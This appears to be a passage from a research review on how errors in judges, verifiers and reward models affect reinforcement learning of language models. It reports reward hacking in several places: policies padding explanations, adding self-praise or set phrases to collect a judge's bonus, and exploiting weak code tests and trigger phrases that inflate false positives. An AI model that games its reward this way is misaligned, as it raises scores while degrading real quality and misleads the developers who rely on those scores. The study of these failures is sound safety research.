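Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys in mathematics. They started from the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, and found that 16.4% were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed that two forms were equivalent. This probably inflated the gains from rewarding wrong answers described in the last section. After removing those cases, Zhu and Kang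 trained the same model on 12,769 problems whose keys were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9 points below that of a model trained with correct keys, and about level with a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

Averaged over several tests, the loss grew gradually from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Even then, nothing like the "python" collapse occurred. The policy still lost some ability, since it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several tries at each.

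Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to class these as errors that the policy can't exploit. The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because the wrong keys were mistakes it already tended to make. It earned this reward problem by problem and became more set in those mistakes, but it had no single feature that would earn a pass on every problem.

The researchers also tried a correction designed for noisy rewards and gave it the true error rates. It didn't help consistently, probably because it assumes that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the question.

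Their other experiment used mistakes that people had made. The task was to turn plain-language questions into database queries, and 372 of the 600 example queries in the sample were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected set. The models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to small models.

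Incomplete tests of computer code did less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 programming tasks. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a newer set of about a hundred per task. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 1.5 points as harmless.

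The original tests did reward faulty code. When Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed them and failed the newer tests, about half were really wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the newer tests. But the share of passes that went to such programs didn't grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in runs with two other small models. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes.

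This is close to what the filter account predicts. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one over the correct one. In about one in eight groups where any program passed, every passing program was wrong. Those groups did push the policy towards bad code, but evidently not strongly enough for the effect to accumulate. There was also little improvement for the faulty tests to reduce, because even with the better tests the models gained only two or three points on new tasks of the same kind.

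### Why some errors spread

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why some errors spread during training and others don't. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the judge accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

Before training, wrong answers received 12.8% of the probability that the network gave to answers the judge accepted. When the judge accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the network reached 97.4% accuracy. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy was 84.0%. Across the ten runs in that condition, the share ranged from 2% to 56%. With a larger learning rate, the shared error spread in all ten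 runs.

The difference arises because all the problems share the network's weights. When the judge accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training pushes the network towards giving that answer on every problem, and when the judge rejects it, training pushes the network away from it. If the judge accepts a mistake on only one problem, the other 63 push against it. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network.

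The same reasoning applies to choosing which errors to fix. In another test, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a judge. One removed a wrong answer that the judge accepted on every problem, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. Fixing the shared error left the network 8 points more accurate at a low learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

By this reasoning, "Certainly" is more dangerous than a faulty test because it earns a pass on every question, while the test accepts only certain wrong programs on one task. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and they haven't tested it on a real language model. The model they used had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers.

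Moya and colleagues derived a more general condition. Suppose the judge passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of passing answers that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to adjust the weights to make correct answers, wrong answers that pass and rejected answers more likely, respectively. Then $q$ grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

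The first term is positive when the adjustments that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour passing errors over correct answers. This could happen if learning medicine also made a policy sound more clinical, and the judge passed anything that sounded clinical. If the two kinds of adjustment conflict, the term is negative and holds the errors back. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so errors that have already spread tend to reinforce themselves.

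The condition describes one moment in training and changes as the weights change. It was also derived for plain gradient ascent on the average score, which doesn't compare answers within groups. Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors in training that does make these comparisons.

### Can a test of the judge predict the outcome?

A judge's error rate before training isn't enough to predict how it will affect a policy trained against it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how well the judge ranks answers. Their measure, *selection error*, is the probability that the judge prefers the worse of two answers, counting ties as half an error.

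The researchers tested this on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a computer's requests according to ten features, and a four-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. They trained the model against judges they had damaged in different ways, and also scored every answer with the true reward.

One judge checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature satisfies that check, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when three mattered. The judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against an exact judge raised the true score to 0.871. Another judge checked only that the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every answer soon passed, so the policy learned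 nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

The judge that allowed padding had a selection error of 0.208, and the one that checked only the decision had 0.504, no better than a coin toss. But selection error alone doesn't separate harmful judges from mild ones. A judge with random errors in 15% of the features it read had a selection error of 0.143, and it slowed learning without teaching the policy a trick. Selection error predicted the type of outcome only when combined with whether the judge tended to score too high or too low and how often it gave every answer in a group the same score. The amount of damage still varied between replications.

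The method can find only the weaknesses that its test answers cover. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test set for the judges, so the test could detect a weakness for padding. It would not have detected a weakness for "Certainly" unless someone had thought to include the word.

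## Are the errors of real judges scattered or systematic?

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers introduced the judge's errors themselves. Those experiments show how each kind of error affects a policy, but not which kinds real judges make. The optimistic argument holds only if real errors are close to random.

The pessimistic argument requires that a judge's errors repeat and that they share a cause a short rule can capture. Researchers have measured repetition much more thoroughly than shared causes.

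### Human raters

People who rate text for AI training often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two collections of human ratings for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same text more than once. In one, a rater scored a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. For requests that meant the same, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

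Averaging over many raters would remove these slips if they were balanced, but in PluriHarms they leaned toward leniency. The more inconsistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. A reward model fitted to everyone's ratings would presumably learn the more lenient standard.

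This doesn't prove that the lenient raters were wrong, since PluriHarms has no correct answers. Careless rating could also produce part of the gap. Someone who picked numbers at random would average 50, which looks lenient if careful raters score most requests higher. Random errors would then lower ratings on average, because nobody can rate above 100. The directional result comes from PluriHarms alone, and the researchers did not test whether filtering the raters produces a better reward model.

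### How much of a model judge's error repeats

A single score from a language model is partly random. For two small OpenAI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 44.7% of the variation in scores to rerunning the judge on the same answers.

Averaging many scores removes most of that luck, and Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured what remains. They had two small open models write 128 solutions to each problem in mathematics, code or puzzles, then score their own solutions repeatedly. For a pair made up of one correct and one wrong solution, let $p$ be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. This error probability splits into two parts:

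$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If the judge misorders a pair half the time, bias and variance are each 0.25. If it misorders the pair 95% of the time, bias is 0.90 and variance only 0.05, because the judge makes the same mistake almost every time. After 20 rounds of scoring, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error, depending on the model and task. The researchers estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% if scoring continued indefinitely.

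One problem was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The answer is 1/576, but 67 of the 128 solutions wrongly assumed that each number was greater than 1 and so gave 576. In 19 out of 20 attempts, the judge gave one of these solutions 10 out of 10. When it scored the same solution alongside three others, it usually gave a 1 or a 2, so it could detect the mistake but didn't check for it when scoring the solution alone.

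Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer only once, so individual rewards contain more random error than these averages do, though that error mostly cancels out over many answers.

Scores also vary more between judges than between reruns of the same judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between three judges as between reruns of one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 73% of the variance on a chatbot safety benchmark to the judges.

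Much of that variation is harmless in training. In the safety benchmark, 43.8% of the variance came from some judges being stricter than others overall. If a judge scores every answer half a point too low, the error disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Disagreements about particular answers, which do not disappear, made up 16.7% of the variance.

### Which answers judges get wrong

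Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by failing correct answers, while language models mostly err by passing wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language-model judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions. In another test, a reward model for mathematics passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones.

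Model judges therefore tend to make errors that a policy can exploit, and some very simple inputs trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were 14.6% and 6.0%.

The evidence on length is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of themselves. Its Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. The 21-judge test used only one set of instructions and ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality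 as well as length, so it could have missed a bias that padding exposes.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated bias from random variation by sending each original prompt twice, then sending versions with one irrelevant change. They define the bias as the share of verdicts that flip after the change minus the share that flip on repetition. If 3% of verdicts flip on repetition and 15% flip when the worse answer gains a fake citation, the bias is 12 percentage points.

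One study tested seven language-model judges and eight *typed decision models*, cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Every typed decision model showed some bias, and emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The language-model judges released in 2026 were less biased, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

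Most of the changes mainly flipped verdicts that the typed decision model was already unsure of, which limits the harm when one answer is clearly better. But in training, one policy writes all the answers in a group, so close comparisons are probably common.

All eight typed decision models also changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A policy can't exploit this because it doesn't choose where its answer appears, and shuffling the order makes the error close to random noise. Reward models mostly avoid the problem by scoring each answer separately. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), they kept the same preference after a swap in 99% to 100% of cases, compared with 40% to 85% for language-model judges. The mistakes reward models make should therefore repeat almost every time.

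### Errors that cluster on the same questions

Judges also err more on some questions than on others. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. They also cite a model judge that marked 49.0% of correct answers wrong on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

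In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it rejects the right one. On hard problems, where a policy most needs to learn, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained an error of this kind.

If judges made mistakes on different questions, a vote among them would correct many of those mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

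To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, record each judge's error on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these errors have variance $s^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between pairs of judges. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

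$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges of the same sort would not help much, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Items on which people disagreed explained only 6.8% of that gap. Groups of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by a similar estimate.

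The majority view isn't always the only reasonable one, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the result was similar on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also used RewardBench and tested newer models:

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
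|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been by chance. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

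Independent random errors would not correlate like this, so these errors must depend on the items. The correlation doesn't show which features of the items cause them.

### When the judge shares the policy's mistakes

A judge can also share mistakes with the policy. Suppose both models learned from web pages that wrongly describe a single dose of ibuprofen as safe with warfarin. The policy repeats this advice, and the judge passes the answer because it learned the same error. The policy already makes the mistake, so it doesn't have to discover a trigger for the judge's error.

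Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models' answers are with a score that adjusts for their accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree on multiple-choice questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right half the time on four-option questions would agree about 33% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.4.

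The researchers then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

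*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or its family more than human raters did, even after the researchers subtracted the preferences of unrelated judges.

Changing the judge can reduce the overlap. When Buvanesh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judge a small Qwen model's solutions, instead of the Qwen model itself, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 in code. GPT-OSS-20B is also a stronger model, so the gain doesn't come only from independence. A Gemma model is a cleaner comparison because it was about as biased as the Qwen judge on code. The Gemma and Qwen judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, so at least some of the errors were specific to one judge rather than caused by the task.

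Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Hossain and colleagues' results for frontier models fit that trend. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as between Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between frontier and small open models.

The cause of the correlation is uncertain. Shared training data is an obvious candidate, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, predicts that shared weights, data and training methods will make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's. Hossain and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate these causes. But they found that training three small judges with Group Relative Policy Optimization slightly reduced the correlation between the judges' errors, so that kind of training alone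 doesn't explain it.

### Why a test-set figure can mislead

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, but the policy's answers change during training, and the judge may miss more of the new errors. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematics solutions from models of different strength. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

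Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judge and the stronger generator both came from the Qwen family, so shared mistakes may explain part of the drop. However, the researchers saw the same trend with nearly every judge they tried.

Overall accuracy can hide a drop like this. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers throughout training. At first, 40% of the policy's answers are correct and the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones. Later, 80% are correct and the judge rejects 17% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is

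$$0.40\times0.95 + 0.60\times0.68 \approx 0.79 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80\times0.95 + 0.20\times0.17 \approx 0.79$$

The accuracy is the same, but Youden's index has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12.

A bias can also go unnoticed because it usually favors the right answer. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), models judged pairs of answers about images and tended to prefer the more informative one. That answer was the wrong one in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A policy that learned to add detail to wrong answers would also make the more informative answer wrong more often.

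Zhou and colleagues compared separate models rather than following one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, and that nobody has directly measured how much these rates understate the errors a policy comes to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to measuring this in their medical runs, where they tracked the credit judges gave by mistake as training went on.

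We also lack a good estimate of how many systematic errors share a cause that a policy could exploit. Buvanesh and colleagues' 66% to 87% covers every consistent mistake, including those specific to a single solution. The most common false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found were on criteria with several parts. A policy could learn that pattern, but the evidence for it comes from one kind of grading.

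Nearly all these measurements also come from tasks with an answer key or an agreed human verdict, but developers rely on judges most where neither exists, such as in open-ended research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgment is systematically flawed on such tasks. If so, comparing model judges with people would not reveal the errors they share.

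## Does training reliably find a judge's errors?

Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, as the pessimistic argument assumes, but only if the policy writes it. For example, a judge may pass every wrong answer that contains a certain odd phrase, but the policy gains nothing from that error until it uses the phrase in an answer. So whether training finds an error depends first on how often the policy triggers it by chance.

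### The chance of producing a trigger

Each of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs produced 128,000 answers. If each answer contains a trigger with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the trigger appears at least once in $N$ answers is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

A one-in-a-thousand trigger would appear about 128 times in such a run. A one-in-a-million trigger would have only a 12% chance of appearing, and raising that chance to 95% would take about three million answers. But developers rarely train only once, and ten runs against the same judge would have a 72% chance of producing the rarer trigger at least once.

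The policy seldom learns an error that appears only once. A single mistaken pass makes the answer only slightly more likely, and it has no effect if every other answer in the group also passes. Even with that slight increase, a trigger that appeared once in 128,000 answers may not appear again before the run ends.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how the starting rate affects learning. They rewarded models for writing one exact line from a film. In one version, only the exact line earned reward, while in the other, similar text earned partial credit. Nothing else earned full reward in either version, so the line didn't have to compete with good answers as it would in ordinary training.

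| Model | Wrote the line before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |

The model that started at 3.5% made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. The four models differ in size and generation, so the starting rate may not be the only reason for their different results. But after supervised training on the line raised the same models' starting rates to between 8% and 43%, all four ended above 92% with the all-or-nothing reward.

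However, there is no general threshold. Clay and colleagues also trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. With the all-or-nothing reward, its success rate rose to only 10.2%, although a similar starting rate had been enough for the film line. With credit for correct intermediate steps, it rose to 92.2%.

Partial credit should help a policy find a judge's errors in the same way. If a judge's score rises a little with each clinical term, the policy can learn to add terms one at a time, without first having to write a fully clinical answer by luck. Rubrics that add up many criteria give this kind of graded score, and so do reward models.

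### Bigger runs and bigger groups

Several features of a training run affect whether it finds a judge's errors, including the number of answers it produces. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained two small Qwen models on programming problems with a checker that had a known weakness. It recorded the *onset* of exploitation, the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit the weakness. Its 325 runs produced 19.3 million answers in total, so a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about 19 times across all the runs, though any single run would probably miss it.

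Onset often came earlier when the policy wrote more answers to each problem, as expected if discovery depends on sampling. But these runs also produced up to four times as many answers at every step, so the result doesn't show that a policy needs fewer answers in total to find the weakness when it writes more per problem.

How often a policy exploited the weakness before training was a poor predictor of onset. Some policies that had exploited it more often took much longer to reach onset than others that had rarely done so. In one setting, two kinds of faulty program passed the checker, and the rarer kind eventually dominated. This may be because the common kind consisted of ordinary mistakes, which differ from problem to problem, while the rarer kind worked in much the same way on every problem. In Li and colleagues' small multiplication experiment, shared errors also spread more easily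 than scattered ones.

The order of the problems also mattered. Runs that started with easy problems reached onset earlier than many others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with the exploit.

### Similar answers can raise one another

The sampling calculation treats each answer as separate, but the same weights produce all of them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula for what this does to a rare answer in a simple kind of policy. Each possible answer $y$ has a list of features $\phi(y)$, and the policy gives it an internal score $s(y)$. The higher the score, the more probable the answer. During training, the score changes at the rate

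$$\frac{ds(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $A(y)$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The first term is the answer's own contribution. The second adds up the contributions of all other answers, each weighted by how similar its features are to those of $y$.

Suppose a wrong answer with a trigger has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 0.5. It adds only 0.0000005 to the rate at which its own score rises. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 20%, the same advantage, and a similarity of 0.3 to the wrong answer. It adds $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ to that rate, which is 60,000 times as much. The wrong answer can therefore become more common before the policy has ever written it. It still becomes less common relative to the correct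 answer, whose score rises faster, at a rate of 0.1.

A feature can also spread when the judge doesn't reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking" and model it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate the change in a trait's average from the trait's association with reproductive success. In language models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. If correct medical answers happen to be more formal, for example, training can make all the policy's answers more formal. If the judge mistakenly rewards very formal wrong answers, training is then much more likely to find that error than it was at the start.

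### A guarantee for improbable answers

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training. They compare two runs that start from the same policy. One uses the true reward. The other uses a judge that errs only on some set of answers $Z$. Let $\pi_0(Z)$ be the starting probability that the policy gives any answer in $Z$, let $\Delta$ be the judge's largest error on those answers, and let $B$ be the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. If

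$$\pi_0(Z) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

then at every moment up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

This is stronger than the point about sampling because the theorem assumes that every possible answer contributes to every update, including those the policy would almost never write. Improbable answers still have little effect, since the update weights each answer by its probability.

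The exponential in the condition comes from compounding. When similar answers earn reward, a rare answer's probability can grow in proportion to its current size. Any small difference between the two policies can widen the same way. A guarantee that covers every possible set of features must allow for the fastest possible compounding throughout training.

As a result, the guarantee weakens very quickly as the training time $T$ grows. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 1$ and a permitted difference of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the faulty answers must have a combined starting probability below about one in 1.1 million at $T = 1$, and below one in 24 billion at $T = 2$. A policy of this kind that chooses between one right and one wrong answer with unrelated features needs about 6.6 units of time to go from 50% to 90% correct. For the guarantee to last that long, the combined starting probability would have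 to be below about $3 \times 10^{-31}$. By then the theorem no longer rules out harm from rare errors, but this doesn't mean harm will occur, since actual growth may be much slower than the worst case.

Another of their theorems suggests how slowly training can find a judge's errors. Suppose the answer with the highest reward is very rare, a common answer earns slightly less, and all the features are unrelated. Training first concentrates on the common answer, and the rare one becomes even rarer. The time the policy needs to escape the common answer grows slightly faster than $1/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the rare answer's starting probability. Shang and colleagues study policies that get stuck on mediocre answers, but the same mathematics applies when a judge rewards a rare, wrong clinical answer slightly more than a common, correct plain one. The policy would settle on correct answers and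 could stay there far longer than any real run lasts. If the two answers have similar features, though, this delay may disappear.

Both theorems rest on three simplifications. The features of each answer are fixed, whereas a real network changes its features as it learns. The policy faces a single question, so the theorems don't cover a trigger that is rare on one question and common on another. Training follows the exact average reward, whereas a real run samples answers at random. Most real runs would never produce a one-in-a-million answer, but a run that did would give that answer a much larger push than training on the average reward would.

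To test the idea on real language models, the researchers trained four small models against 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward model would produce the best policy. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions. This isn't a direct test of the theorem, partly because they weighted each answer by its average probability per token, which discounts improbable answers much less than the theorem does.

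### Eight runs with a known bias

The most direct evidence on whether training finds a judge's errors comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with two judges. One graded each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score was the measure of true quality. The other checked only for one chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 when the feature was present. They tested four features on each of two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

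The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those six, it took between 68 and 478 training steps for the bonus to clearly raise the total score and for the feature to become common among high-scoring answers. In the other two, the policy had not exploited the bonus by the end of training.

| Rewarded feature | Produced on request | Onset, instructions | Odds ratio, instructions | Onset, medicine | Odds ratio, medicine |
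|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100% | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Kind closing phrases | 99% | never | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Praise of its own answer | 95% | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |
| A fixed layout | 66% | 301 | 0.86 | never | – |

Finding the bonus could make a policy worse at its task. After training with the bonus for self-praise, the medical policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without any bonus.

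The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to occur in good answers. If $F$ means that an answer has the feature, $G$ that it is good and $\bar G$ that it isn't, the ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(F \mid G)\,/\,(1-P(F \mid G))}{P(F \mid \bar G)\,/\,(1-P(F \mid \bar G))}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature and quality are unrelated. If 5% of good answers and 10% of bad ones have the feature, the ratio is about 0.47. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any policy had reached onset.

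Within each kind of task, the policy exploited the bonus later when the odds ratio was lower. If a feature tends to occur in bad answers, their lower quality cancels much of the bonus. For example, if answers with self-praise are on average 0.3 worse on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.2 ahead. If a feature tends to occur in good answers, training spreads it along with them, as in the hitchhiking described by Soubki and colleagues. The odds ratio resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues used to predict how much damage a trigger would do, but here it is linked to how soon the damage starts.

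The pattern is weaker across tasks. Wang and colleagues say that it held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1, but their figures for the two settings they reran are mixed. With either bonus, the fixed layout on instruction tasks had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on medical questions, yet its onset came 180 to 190 steps later, so something other than the odds ratio must explain that difference.

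One possible factor is how easily the policy can produce the feature. When asked to include each feature, the untrained model managed the words every time but the layout in only 66% of attempts. The researchers argue that this difficulty affects how fast exploitation grows after onset. The share of medical answers using the words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps, while the share using the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The difficulty may well delay onset too, since the policy has to produce the layout before training can reward it.

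The policy also found the errors sooner when the bonus was larger. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset for the words in medicine from step 133 to step 70, and the onset for the layout on instruction tasks from step 316 to step 262. Even the smallest bonus tried was enough for the policy to find both.

The policy found the kind closing phrases faster than any other feature in one task but never found them in the other. The model could write them almost every time when asked, so ability wasn't the obstacle. Discovery depends on what the policy writes without being asked, and a kind closing phrase comes naturally after medical advice but rarely after a task such as writing text that meets a list of constraints. Wang and colleagues think the policy would have found both missed features with much longer training, but they haven't tested this.

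Gupta and Joshi count this among the studies that rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. That matters more if onset varies widely between identical runs. In Deng and colleagues' programming experiments, the median onset of five runs differed by 23.5% on average from the median of five more runs with the same settings. The difference between steps 91 and 116 could be luck if the variation is similar here, but the difference between steps 68 and 478 is almost certainly too large for that.

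### Repeated runs, other models and earlier training

Chance can also decide whether a policy exploits an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy ten times on mathematics problems against a language-model judge with an exploitable weakness. Five runs collapsed, most within about 170 steps, and five did not. Sampling luck could explain this split, because a trigger that turns up 0.7 times per run on average would be absent from about half of all runs. Random changes to the policy in the early steps could also explain it, if some policies produced the trigger and then stopped producing it.

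Model families also differ in how readily they learn to exploit a weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples from another model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples happened to exploit the weakness. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, exploited it little or not at all.

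Two out of six is not clearly more than two out of eight, so the study doesn't show that the examples made discovery more common, but the outcome was worse. The finding matters for the sampling argument because a policy that learns from another model's answers can start with a trigger it would hardly ever have produced by itself. If developers train new models on the output of old ones, an error only needs to be discovered once.

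Most published training studies use Qwen models, according to the survey, and Qwen models exploited the weakness most readily here. Exploitation may therefore be less common in other models than the literature suggests.

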